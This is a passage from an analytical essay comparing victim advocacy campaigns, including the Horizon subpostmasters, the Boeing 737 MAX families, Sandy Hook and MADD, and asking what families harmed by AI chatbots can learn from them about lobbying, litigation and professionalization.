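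Former members of the 9/11 Commission formed a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to follow up on the commission's 41 recommendations. In 2005 it assessed 28 of them and rated progress on at least 19 as minimal, insufficient or unsatisfactory, according to ASIS's *9/11 Commission Dismayed by Inaction* (2005). Ten years after the attacks, the commission's two former chairmen still reported disorganized congressional oversight and poor emergency communications, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Congressional reform and interoperability still plagued by systematic problems*.

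The committee had been entirely independent, but it had no staff or income to continue the work once its members no longer wanted to do it. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, by contrast, became a large professional organization. Individual relatives did keep campaigning. After committee member Beverly Eckert died on Flight 3407, her sister Karen became one of the advocates for the airline safety law.

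### A well-organized failure

The Sandy Hook families failed to get a modest background check proposal through the Senate, despite public sympathy and presidential support. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The following April, parents spent a week lobbying senators to extend background checks to private gun sales at shows and online. The Senate voted 68 to 31 on April 11 to open debate, but six days later the proposal received 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed, as Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) reported. Only four Republicans supported it.

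The families did organize. MPR News' *Gun control lobby takes note of opposition's success* (2013) describes a record surge of grassroots activity that year and more political money than ever for tighter gun laws. Sandy Hook Promise's *Mark Barden, Father Who Lost Son at Sandy Hook Elementary*, a statement by a group of Newtown families, cites polls in which more than 90 percent of Americans favored wider background checks. Hudak's *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013), published by the Brookings Institution the next day, argues that 45 senators had feared interest groups that spoke for about a tenth of the public.

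Four campaigns cannot prove why some victim groups win, but setting them side by side narrows the possible explanations.

| Campaign | Cause of the harm | Whose conduct had to change | Remedy at hand | Organized opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight 3407** | Pilot error and poor training | Airlines, under one regulator | An existing pilot certificate | Airlines, with the pilots' union on the other side |
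| **Danny Keysar** | A defective crib | Manufacturers, under one regulator | Voluntary standards and registration cards | Four votes against in Congress |
| **September 11** | Government failures not yet understood | Federal agencies | A public inquiry | The White House at first, then some House Republicans |
| **Sandy Hook** | A gunman using his mother's legally owned guns | Private gun sellers nationwide | Background checks already used by dealers | The gun lobby and its voters |

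Victim groups can win a law that would not have prevented the disaster that prompted it. Congress passed the 1,500-hour rule, although it would not have grounded the pilots of Flight 3407. Wider background checks would not have stopped the Newtown gunman, but that alone does not explain why Congress did not pass them. A group also does not need to know the cause of a disaster before it campaigns, since the September 11 families campaigned to find it out. A remedy that already exists in some form helps, because legislators can adopt it without inventing anything, but it is not enough, since the Sandy Hook families had one too.

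The clearest difference between the failed campaign and the successful ones is who opposed them. Airlines could hire lobbyists, but they could not threaten a senator with thousands of angry voters, and their own pilots disagreed with them. The gun lobby had members in every state who cared about the issue and would remember the vote. It also needed only 41 senators to block a bill. The successful campaigns also benefited from having a single regulator, because Congress could give one agency an order and the families could then watch that agency. No single office controls private gun sales in the same way.

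Victim groups may not win a new law even when conditions favor them. The families of the 67 people killed in the 2025 midair collision over Washington have the advantage of an identified hazard, a single regulator and 33 recommendations from the NTSB. Funk (2026), in *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision*, reported that the NTSB was still dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of the recommendations. The House and Senate had passed competing bills, and in September 2026 lawmakers were still trying to combine them.

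Opposition can also return after a vote. The airlines lost in Congress in 2010, then tried to weaken the law through an advisory committee, an exemption request and a clause in a funding bill, all of which attract less attention than a crash. AI developers resemble airlines more than the gun lobby because they have money and expertise but no mass membership that votes on their behalf. Families therefore have a fair chance of winning laws on chatbots while a death is in the news, but the developers' best opportunities to weaken those laws will come later, in proceedings that only a group still paying attention would notice.

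## Can they expose wrongdoing and force enforcement?

Officials had already accepted that something had gone wrong in the Flight 3407 and crib safety cases, so the families did not have to prove it. Victims have a harder task when the organization they blame denies the harm and holds the evidence. A group of British subpostmasters needed ten years to get a court ruling that faulty software could have made them look like thieves. Clearing most of the convicted subpostmasters took more than four years after that. Relatives of the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes proved in a US court that Boeing's fraud had caused the deaths, but they could not make the government put the company on trial.

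### The subpostmasters and Horizon

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local branches for Post Office Limited, which the British government owns. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu developed. Defects in Horizon made money appear to be missing when nobody had taken it. The Post Office told subpostmasters to cover the shortfalls themselves, and it prosecuted many of them. Between 1999 and 2015 courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon data.

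The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself, so it didn't have to convince the police or a public prosecutor. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of that evidence.

Subpostmasters already had a durable organization to speak for them, but it wasn't independent of the Post Office. The National Federation of SubPostmasters, a trade association founded in 1897, had a right to be consulted by the Post Office but came to get most of its income from the company. Under a 2015 funding agreement, it could lose that money if it campaigned publicly against the Post Office or took it to court. The federation defended Horizon for years.

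Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, lost his contract in 2003 in a dispute over a shortfall that Horizon had created. He began looking for others in the same position. In 2009, after a computing magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters, he and others founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Many members said the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble, which they knew was false once they met. An unexplained shortfall at one branch looks like theft or carelessness until dozens of other branches report the same problem, which suggests that the software is at fault.

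The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable. The alliance took its complaint to the minister for postal services, the official best placed to act. He at first refused to meet Bates in 2010, saying that the government did not involve itself in running the company, and sent the alliance back to the Post Office.

### Second Sight loses its access

A group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot, who had an affected subpostmaster in his constituency, pressed the Post Office to allow an outside review. In July 2012 it hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, with the alliance's agreement. The investigators had the expertise the alliance lacked, but the Post Office paid them and controlled the files.

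Second Sight's interim report in July 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office had disclosed both defects to the investigators. The report also said the investigators had so far found no system-wide problem, and the Post Office publicized that finding. The same month, a barrister advising the Post Office warned it that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in its prosecutions had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. People those courts had convicted needed this information to appeal, but they did not learn of the warning until 2020.

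The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme, to which 150 subpostmasters applied, and Second Sight examined their cases. The firm asked for the complete prosecution files but did not get them, as one of its two directors told a parliamentary committee in February 2015. The next month the Post Office ended the firm's contract, just before its final report was due. Journalists obtained the report, in which Second Sight concluded that the Post Office often failed to look for the cause of a shortfall before it demanded the money or prosecuted.

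The investigation gave the alliance's complaints credibility they had lacked. But the Post Office could cut off the investigators once they asked for the most damaging files, and neither the alliance nor the MPs could stop it.

### The lawsuit and its price

The alliance then sued. Bates and 554 other subpostmasters brought a group action in the High Court, and an outside investor paid their costs in return for a share of any award. As claimants, they could ask a judge to order the Post Office to hand over documents. The Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the claimants' experts eventually got access to it. A former Fujitsu engineer, who had first spoken to the BBC in 2015, testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

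In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled largely for the subpostmasters on the meaning of their contracts. The Post Office accused him of apparent bias and unsuccessfully asked him to step down. In December he ruled that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls, and he compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat.

The two sides had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million. About £46 million of that, or four-fifths, went on legal and funding costs, leaving an average of roughly £21,000 for each of the 555 claimants, some of whom had lost their homes and businesses. The claimants had paid for a ruling that also helped hundreds of subpostmasters who had not sued, an unequal burden that Olson's theory predicts.

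The ruling gave convicted people a basis for appeal, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in one day. But each appeal needed its own review, and by the start of 2024 the courts had cleared fewer than a hundred people. That January, ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part television drama about the campaign. Within days the prime minister promised a law, and in May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

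| Stage of the campaign | How long it took | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Organizing and pressing for an investigator** | 2009 to July 2012 | Members compared cases and won over MPs |
| **Second Sight's investigation** | July 2012 to March 2015 | Independent criticism, but no full prosecution files |
| **The group lawsuit** | March 2015 to December 2019 | Fujitsu's error records and a finding against Horizon |
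| **Clearing the convicted** | December 2019 to May 2024 | Individual appeals, then a law |

The lawsuit broke the secrecy because it was the only stage before 2020 at which someone other than the Post Office could decide what it had to reveal. The drama made millions of people care about a four-year-old judgment, though careful newspaper readers could already have known most of what the drama disclosed. The government then did in months what it could have done much earlier.

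A public inquiry began in 2020 and gained the power to compel witnesses in 2021. In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, the inquiry found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce false data. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least seven. The volume covered the human suffering and compensation, and left the question of blame for later.

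The fight for compensation has also been long. Hyde argues that the claims process has been slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged ministers to settle the remaining shortfall claims by the end of the year and asked Fujitsu for an immediate interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

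The 2024 law also left out about 100 prosecutions by the government's benefits department. A slow review of those cases was still unfinished in July 2026, according to *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) in Computer Weekly, the magazine that broke the story in 2009.

The alliance has had more official help with this follow-up than the September 11 families did. The government tracks the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, which it updated in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026). Bates kept campaigning after the settlement, the drama and a knighthood, but he was seeking redress for past wrongs, which is different from checking how the Post Office treats subpostmasters now.

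### The Boeing families become crime victims

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a software function called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only in an extreme high-speed turn that airline pilots never make on a normal flight. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, including takeoff and landing.

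Boeing employees hid this change from the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new version of a plane. The group approved a course that pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. More rigorous training, in a flight simulator, could have cost Boeing and its customers tens of millions of dollars.

In February 2020 a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines victims' families asked the Justice Department whether it was investigating. An official wrote back that she knew of no open case, although the department had been investigating Boeing for about a year. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. On the same day, without having consulted the families, they filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing accepted responsibility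 for the fraud and agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $500 million to the victims' heirs and $1.77 billion to its airline customers.

That December, more than a dozen relatives and representatives of people killed in the crashes went to court under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. This 2004 law gives victims of federal crimes the right to confer with prosecutors, to be told promptly of any plea bargain or deferred prosecution agreement, and to be treated fairly. The Justice Department argued that those killed were not crime victims because the charge concerned defrauding the FAA.

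The families therefore had to prove that the fraud had caused the crashes. They called expert witnesses, including a pilot and flight instructor who had held several positions at the FAA, and neither Boeing nor the government contradicted the witnesses' factual evidence. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022), Judge Reed O'Connor concluded that the FAA group would have required simulator training if it had known the truth about MCAS. Because foreign regulators routinely follow the group's decisions, pilots abroad would have received better training too. He therefore found that the crashes would not have happened without the fraud.

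This was a substantial achievement, because prosecutors had described a deception of officials and the families got a federal court to connect it to 346 deaths. They also won a public arraignment in January 2023, at which Boeing pleaded not guilty despite its admissions in the agreement. O'Connor ordered the company not to commit another crime while the case was open.

### A right to be heard but not to decide

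The families wanted the court to remove Boeing's protection from prosecution and order the government to hand over its evidence. O'Connor refused both requests in February 2023, saying that he had "immense sympathy" for them but no authority over the agreement. In December 2023, the appeals court agreed. Higginson (2023), in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, explained that officials, not judges or victims, decide whom to prosecute, and that a court cannot rewrite a deal between prosecutors and a company. But he added that the trial judge would have to uphold the victims' rights and the public interest if the government later asked to close the case, and that the families' petition was premature until then.

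Another accident reopened the case in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight days before the agreement's three-year term ended. That May, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent fraud. The department's official chronology of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, lists the two deals that followed.

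| Agreement | What would happen to the charge | Who would check Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deferred prosecution, January 2021** | Dropped after three years of compliance | Boeing, reporting to prosecutors | Prosecutors found a breach in May 2024 |
| **Guilty plea, July 2024** | Conviction | An independent monitor | Judge rejected it in December 2024 |
| **Non-prosecution, May 2025** | Dropped, but prosecutors could refile it after a breach | A consultant chosen by Boeing | Judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

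The families who had gone to court opposed the guilty plea as too lenient. O'Connor rejected it mainly because of how the government planned to choose the monitor. The next deal had neither a conviction nor an independent monitor. According to FlightGlobal, the new deal required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million to the victims' beneficiaries and $455 million toward better compliance. The families could not have known that a new administration would offer Boeing easier terms, and the judge had his own reasons for refusing the plea. Even so, the episode supports Ayres and Braithwaite's worry that advocates may turn down a dull compromise and end up with less.

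The families also disagreed with each other. Justice Department lawyers said that relatives of 110 victims either supported resolving the case without a trial or did not oppose the 2025 agreement (Fortune, 2025). Thirty-one families later appealed, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Giving a veto to the families who wanted a trial would have overridden those who preferred to finish the case, which is one good reason to leave the decision with a public official.

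O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, while agreeing with much of what the objecting families had said. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", and he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. But he decided he could not block a dismissal merely because he thought it was against the public interest. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, argued that the earlier appeal ruling had given O'Connor the power to do so. Cassell's blog post for The Volokh Conspiracy, *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), quotes the order at length.

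The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed on March 31, 2026, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. It held that the complaint about the secret 2021 negotiations was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from the resulting agreement. On the 2025 deal, it held that a video call two weeks before the signing had satisfied the families' right to confer. It also held that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review whether dropping the case served the public.

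In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Cassell called the ruling a "cruel judicial bait-and-switch" because the same court had found the families too early in 2023 and now found them too late. He was arguing for his clients, but the contradiction is hard to explain away. The Justice Department violated the families' right to confer in 2021, as O'Connor had found, and no court ever gave them a remedy. The families asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gave corporate defendants a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused on May 26 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

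The families have had more success in civil court, though mainly in winning money. In a 2021 agreement, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash and families gave up claims for punitive damages, so later trials have dealt with how much Boeing owes. In August 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

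That month, Naoise Connolly Ryan, the widow named in both appeal rulings, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Payments from the $444.5 million fund were set to begin in September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

### What the victims added and what they needed from others

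Both groups kept pressing their cases after the responsible officials had stopped pursuing the wrongdoing or ignored it. British ministers deferred to the managers of the Post Office, which the government owned. American prosecutors had a confession and preferred to settle. Neither government had much to gain from a long fight, while the victims could not easily move on.

The subpostmasters also had information that no regulator had collected. Together, their records and recollections suggested a fault in the system long before anyone outside the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine the software. The Boeing families had no comparable knowledge of how MCAS worked, but they had legal standing. As representatives of the dead, they could demand a hearing, which an aviation expert or a worried passenger could not.

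But victims have more power in their own lawsuit than in a government prosecution. The subpostmasters were claimants, so they could seek documents and get a ruling, and the Post Office could not end the case without winning it or settling with them. The Boeing families had a right to speak in a criminal case that belonged to the Justice Department, which could withhold its evidence from them and then drop the charge. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted outside groups to have the regulator's information and its power to prosecute, but the Crime Victims' Rights Act gave the Boeing families neither.

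Families who sue AI developers have the stronger position of claimants, but they face the same pressure to settle before the evidence becomes public. The subpostmasters settled only after the trial on Horizon's defects, so the judge could still publish his findings. If they had settled a year earlier, they might have received as much money while exposing far less.

Neither group established the technical facts alone. The subpostmasters relied on reporters, forensic accountants, a former Fujitsu engineer and a judge with the power to order disclosure. The Boeing families drew on official investigations and the company's admissions, and they needed former aviation insiders to explain how the deception had affected pilot training. Both groups kept these efforts going for years but could not speed them up much. Horizon stayed in use throughout the subpostmasters' campaign, so a 2019 ruling still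 concerned a system that branches relied on. An AI developer may replace a model several times before a comparable case reaches trial.

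## What happens when a victim group becomes professional?

Hiring professional staff is the obvious way for a victim group to avoid closing down as the September 11 families' committee did. Few groups have tried it for as long as Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). A bereaved mother founded MADD in 1980, and its board removed her in 1985. In 2026 the organization was still grading states on their drunk-driving laws.

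### Five years under Candy Lightner

On May 3, 1980, a drunk driver with several earlier convictions killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked to a church carnival in Fair Oaks, California. According to MADD, the driver had been out of jail for two days after a fourth arrest. Cari's mother, Candy, founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers that year. Cindi Lamb, a Maryland woman whose baby daughter had been paralyzed in a crash with another repeat offender, soon joined her. In 1984 the group changed "Drivers" to "Driving" to show that it opposed the act rather than the person.

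The problem was known before MADD. A 1968 report had estimated that drinking contributed to 25,000 road deaths a year. But Lerner's *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* recounts that police and prosecutors still treated these deaths as accidents, and that drivers who had killed someone often pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Lightner made people care by telling her daughter's story on national television and repeatedly visiting the offices of California's governor.

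MADD grew quickly, from 11 chapters at the end of 1981 to more than 70 by the following fall, according to a history of the group in the files of the Alaska Legislature. NBC broadcast a film about Lightner in March 1983, and another 122 chapters had opened by the end of that month. Volunteers picketed state capitols, sat in courtrooms to watch how judges sentenced drunk drivers, and helped bereaved families. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, gave MADD an early grant of $65,000 to develop chapters.

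MADD won its biggest early victory in July 1984, when President Reagan signed a law that withheld highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The alcohol industry had fought the change. Half the states already had a drinking age of 21, and the rest adopted it by 1988.

### The board removes its founder

By late 1985 MADD had 367 chapters and 600,000 dues-paying members, according to D Magazine. The Better Business Bureau alleged that the group spent 70 percent of its budget on fundraising and management and only 27 percent on programs. One MADD official said the board had decided that Lightner's job was too big for one person, and that she would not accept a smaller role.

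Her contract ran out in June, and the board refused her request for a $10,000 bonus. When she threatened to leave, it gave daily management to a six-member committee. On October 11 the board removed her as an officer and kept her on as a consultant at $7,000 a month. The new president, Norma Phillips, had lost a 24-year-old son to a drunk driver, so a victim still spoke for the group.

Many volunteers were angry. Marinelle Timmons, who led MADD in Texas, predicted that the organization would fade because "you can't have an activist in a structured corporation." Chapter presidents demanded nine of the 17 board seats and a procedure for recalling any board member. Ayres and Braithwaite would have wanted members to have that power before such a dispute.

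Still, the board was probably right that MADD needed to be able to run without Lightner. She told the magazine that there was "not much more to do that's controversial" about drunk driving. But the fight over a national 0.08 percent alcohol limit lay ahead, and it took almost twenty years to finish. In October 2000, President Clinton signed a law pressing states to adopt the limit, and all had done so by 2004. If MADD had depended on its founder's interest, it might have missed that fight.

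### How members lose control

Timmons's fear has a long history in sociology. Robert Michels studied European socialist parties before the First World War and concluded that even organizations devoted to democracy end up under the control of a few leaders. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". A large organization needs full-time officials, and they gradually gain control of its money and information, while most members are too busy or too deferential to challenge them. *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman, 1994) describes scholars' expectation that leaders will then avoid provoking powerful opponents, to protect the organization and their own careers.

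Leaders can control decisions while appearing to consult everyone. In *Managing Democracy in Social Movement Organizations*, Choi-Fitzpatrick observed leaders keeping decisions in their own hands by manipulating procedures and choosing language to reinforce them.

MADD only partly fits this theory. Its board made the most important decision in the group's history without the chapters, as Michels would have expected. But it removed an entrenched leader instead of protecting her, and MADD later fought the alcohol industry over the 0.08 limit. Kleidman notes that other researchers have found some unions that stayed democratic and some paid leaders who were more radical than their members, so the iron law is better understood as a tendency.

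Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued instead in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that poor people win concessions mainly through disruption, such as strikes and riots, and that organizers who build formal associations divert energy from disruption. Paid staff are also easier for officials to win over than an angry crowd. The argument applies less well to MADD, whose influence came more from public sympathy than from disruption. A group that relies mainly on television interviews with its members loses less by becoming a formal organization.

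Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of 13 organizations in the abortion-rights movement is more useful for judging a watchdog. She distinguishes entrepreneurs, who found groups, from professionals, who stabilize them, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison course reading list, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*. She found that formal structures and paid managers helped groups survive quiet periods but also led them to prefer conventional tactics. NARAL, a national abortion-rights group, became more professional after *Roe v. Wade*. *Movement and countermovement mobilization in the US abortion conflict* cites Staggenborg's finding that this helped it survive, lobby and litigate. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) also links professionalization to survival and to less tactical innovation.

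This preference for conventional tactics may hurt a protest movement, but a watchdog needs such tactics because someone has to read draft regulations, answer consultations and notice a clause in a funding bill. The Flight 3407 families did this work as volunteers, but they had unusual stamina and only one regulator to follow.

In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), Theda Skocpol argued that many American associations had once been federations whose members met locally and elected officers, and that professionally run groups had largely replaced them since the 1960s. A member of one of these newer groups is often just a donor, who can stop giving but has no vote and may never meet another member.

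MADD had both kinds of member from early on, since it recruited donors by mail while its chapters recruited volunteers. In 1985 the chapters were still supposed to send headquarters 8 percent of what they raised, but the new leaders abolished this charge. NonProfit PRO's *Driving Home the Point* describes a later period in which headquarters instead raised most of the money and distributed it to 600 affiliates, many of which had grown complacent. A chapter that relies on headquarters for its income is in a weak position to demand seats on the board.

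People founding new movement organizations still often chose a national body with local chapters, despite the growth of purely professional groups (McCarthy, 2005).

### What happened inside the chapters

In a 1996 study of the movement against drunk driving, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson surveyed leaders of local chapters of MADD and of Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID), which a journalist had founded two years before MADD. They tested what helped the groups attract members, volunteers and money. The leaders' own effort, their strategies and the way they organized the chapter all mattered, even in groups with a famous national name.

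*Understanding Activist Leadership Effort in the Movement Opposing Drinking and Driving* (Dorius and McCarthy, 2011) examined why some local MADD and RID leaders worked more hours per week than others. Its model explained 45 percent of the variation. Leaders tended to work longer hours in chapters that had more complex formal structures and did more to support victims. Both factors predicted effort better than the leaders' personal characteristics did, although the link with formal structure held almost entirely for women.

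These results count against the idea that bureaucracy always discourages volunteers. They don't prove that committees motivate people, since hardworking leaders may create more committees. The finding about victim support is easier to explain, because helping a newly bereaved family gives a volunteer something worthwhile to do when no bill is pending and gives the family the kind of individual reward for joining that Olson described.

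Kleidman found mixed effects in the peace movement. He studied the organizations that coordinated three American peace campaigns between 1936 and 1986, and had been active in the last campaign. In each one, paid staff discouraged some kinds of volunteer work, took over others and made others easier. The effect of hiring staff therefore depends partly on what they are hired to do. A lobbyist who testifies in place of parents may weaken a group's membership, but an organizer strengthens it by training parents to testify.

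MADD became a large employer. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, it began receiving significant federal money in the 1990s and was spending $20 million a year on salaries by 2009. But *Clinical Action against Drunk Driving*, a medical journal article, described it as mostly a volunteer organization, with fewer than 500 employees. MADD has also kept a role for victims in its leadership. Its national presidents have included Alex Otte, who was severely injured by a drunk boat operator when she was 13, but a professional chief executive, Stacey Stewart, took charge of the organization.

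### The founder changes sides

In early 1994 Lightner went to work for Berman & Co., a lobbying firm, where her clients included restaurants that served alcohol. *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*, an encyclopedia entry, says her task was to persuade states, on behalf of the American Beverage Institute, not to lower their alcohol limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Company She Keeps* (1994), she considered the job compatible with her earlier campaign.

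In 2002 Lightner charged that MADD had become "neo-prohibitionist", meaning that it now opposed drinking itself. She wanted it to concentrate on the most dangerous drivers. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2002) made a similar accusation and repeated her worry that the movement had "lost direction", a remark taken from the website of a group representing restaurants and taverns.

Her complaint has some merit. In the late 1990s MADD added preventing underage drinking to its mission, which goes beyond stopping drunk driving. But the group had already campaigned for a higher drinking age while she led it, and the 0.08 limit was directly about driving. Her view also matched the interests of the industry that had employed her, although she may have held it sincerely.

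Lightner's career complicates the idea that a bereaved parent is especially hard to capture. She had as strong a personal motive as anyone in the movement, yet within nine years of leaving MADD she was working for businesses that opposed its next big reform. MADD kept going without her, because staff and a board can protect a cause when its founder changes, although sometimes it is the founder who protects the cause from the staff.

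### A problem that suited almost everyone

The sociologist Craig Reinarman thought the trouble had started much earlier, when MADD chose whom to blame. The Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem* summarizes his 1988 article. MADD portrayed drunk drivers as violent killers, whereas the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, attacked the alcohol industry's advertising. Politicians could support MADD without making enemies. Television networks could broadcast the mothers' stories without offending beer advertisers, and alcohol producers could support the campaign because it diverted attention from their own part in the problem. MADD's emphasis on personal responsibility also matched the politics of the Reagan years.

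This explains well why MADD rose so fast while groups with broader aims struggled. It is less convincing as an account of everything MADD wanted, because the group also supported measures that did not rely only on punishing drivers. By the time Reinarman's article appeared, MADD had helped to raise the drinking age against the industry's opposition. In 1985 its new leaders also wanted laws to make bartenders liable for accidents that their drunk customers caused.

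Even so, MADD could have achieved much of its program without questioning an alcohol company about its marketing. It later formed partnerships with Anheuser-Busch and Diageo, two of the largest alcohol companies. A campaign about AI could develop the same way if it blamed vulnerable users or inattentive parents and ignored the chatbot's design, and developers would have little reason to resist it.

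### Did MADD save lives?

MADD says it has helped save nearly 330,000 lives. Philanthropy Roundtable puts the total at about 300,000 by 2015. Estimates this large appear to count most of the fall in deaths since 1980 as lives saved, but that fall had many causes.

The starting point is also uncertain. MADD's timeline compares nearly 25,000 deaths in "alcohol-related" crashes before MADD's founding with 10,076 deaths "due to drunk driving" in 2013. The first category is broader, so some of the difference comes from the change in category.

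The case for MADD depends on two claims, that it helped to pass laws and that those laws prevented deaths. The second claim has fairly good support. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, a research review, found that the higher drinking age, lower alcohol limits and quick suspension of licenses were each associated with fewer alcohol-related deaths. *Preventing Impaired Driving* reports that 20 of 29 studies found significantly fewer crashes and deaths among people under 21 after the drinking age rose.

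Other researchers are less sure. *Does the minimum legal drinking age save lives* argues that any national benefit came from states that raised the age before the federal government pressed them to, and that this benefit faded soon after they did so. If so, the federal law that MADD won in 1984 achieved less than its supporters claim. Durna, in *MADD (Mothers Against Drunk Driving), drunk driving Laws, and deterrence*, describes the research on deterrent laws as mixed and unable to explain the fall in deaths.

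Cars and roads were also becoming safer, and attitudes were changing. The Harvard School of Public Health ran a national campaign to promote designated drivers, though it credits MADD with building public understanding first. MADD's effect is almost impossible to separate from that of the Harvard campaign, because MADD made other groups' campaigns work better.

The first link, between MADD and the laws, is also hard to measure, because many states would have tightened their rules eventually. PoliSciData's *When Advocacy Replaces Learning* summarizes a study of state laws between 1983 and 2000, which found that states adopted broader versions of policies that had succeeded elsewhere. The title suggests that MADD's lobbying could replace that learning. Lobbying can spread a good law faster, but it can also spread a law before anyone knows whether it works.

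MADD very probably saved many lives by speeding up useful laws and making drunk driving shameful. No one can say how many, even though the government counts road deaths every year and police can measure a driver's blood alcohol. Advocates for people harmed by AI have no comparable figures, so they will find it even harder to show that their work is effective.

### The car that stops a drunk driver

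In 2021 MADD won what it called the most important legislation in its history. Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The system has to work passively, so the driver doesn't have to blow into a tube. MADD cited an estimate that the technology would prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

The final rule was due by November 15, 2024. Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, reminded the agency that it had missed the deadline. In its February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), NHTSA gave no date for a rule and said no product on sale could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the mandate, reported that the agency had still not formally proposed a rule by late October.

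NHTSA has a serious technical argument. Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year, and drove while impaired by alcohol about 127 million times in 2020. A system that judged 99.9 percent of trips correctly would still make about 227 million errors a year, nearly all of them involving sober drivers. Since it would catch about 127 million impaired trips, almost two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA's own estimate is lower, at millions to tens of millions of errors, but the agency considers even that too many. It also warns that stopping a car in a traffic lane could be dangerous.

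However, the agency is often late even when the technology is ready. *NHTSA facing implementation backlog on mandated safety rules* reports that Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015 and NHTSA had finished six by 2022, all after their deadlines. Missing this deadline had little consequence beyond having to send Congress an annual explanation, whereas states that resisted the higher drinking age stood to lose highway money.

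Delay has given opponents time to organize. They call the technology a "kill switch", and in July 2026 Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal the mandate, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, 2026). CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* described a House repeal bill as still in committee. The mandate therefore remains law, but no carmaker has to comply yet. Alcohol-impaired crashes killed 11,904 people in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026).

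MADD has the staff to keep campaigning on several issues while it waits. Its *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), published in June, gave half the states failing grades on laws about breath-testing devices for convicted drivers. A volunteer group would struggle to keep up that work more than forty years after its founding, and sustaining it justifies some loss of member control. The loss is no longer justified if members can't replace leaders who grow too close to the companies they should be watching.

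MADD's endurance does not give it the means to judge NHTSA's excuse that the sensors are not ready. The agency relied partly on industry experts for that view, and the companies developing the sensors hold much of the evidence. To contest such a claim, a victim group needs not only patient lobbyists but also its own engineers or access to independent tests.

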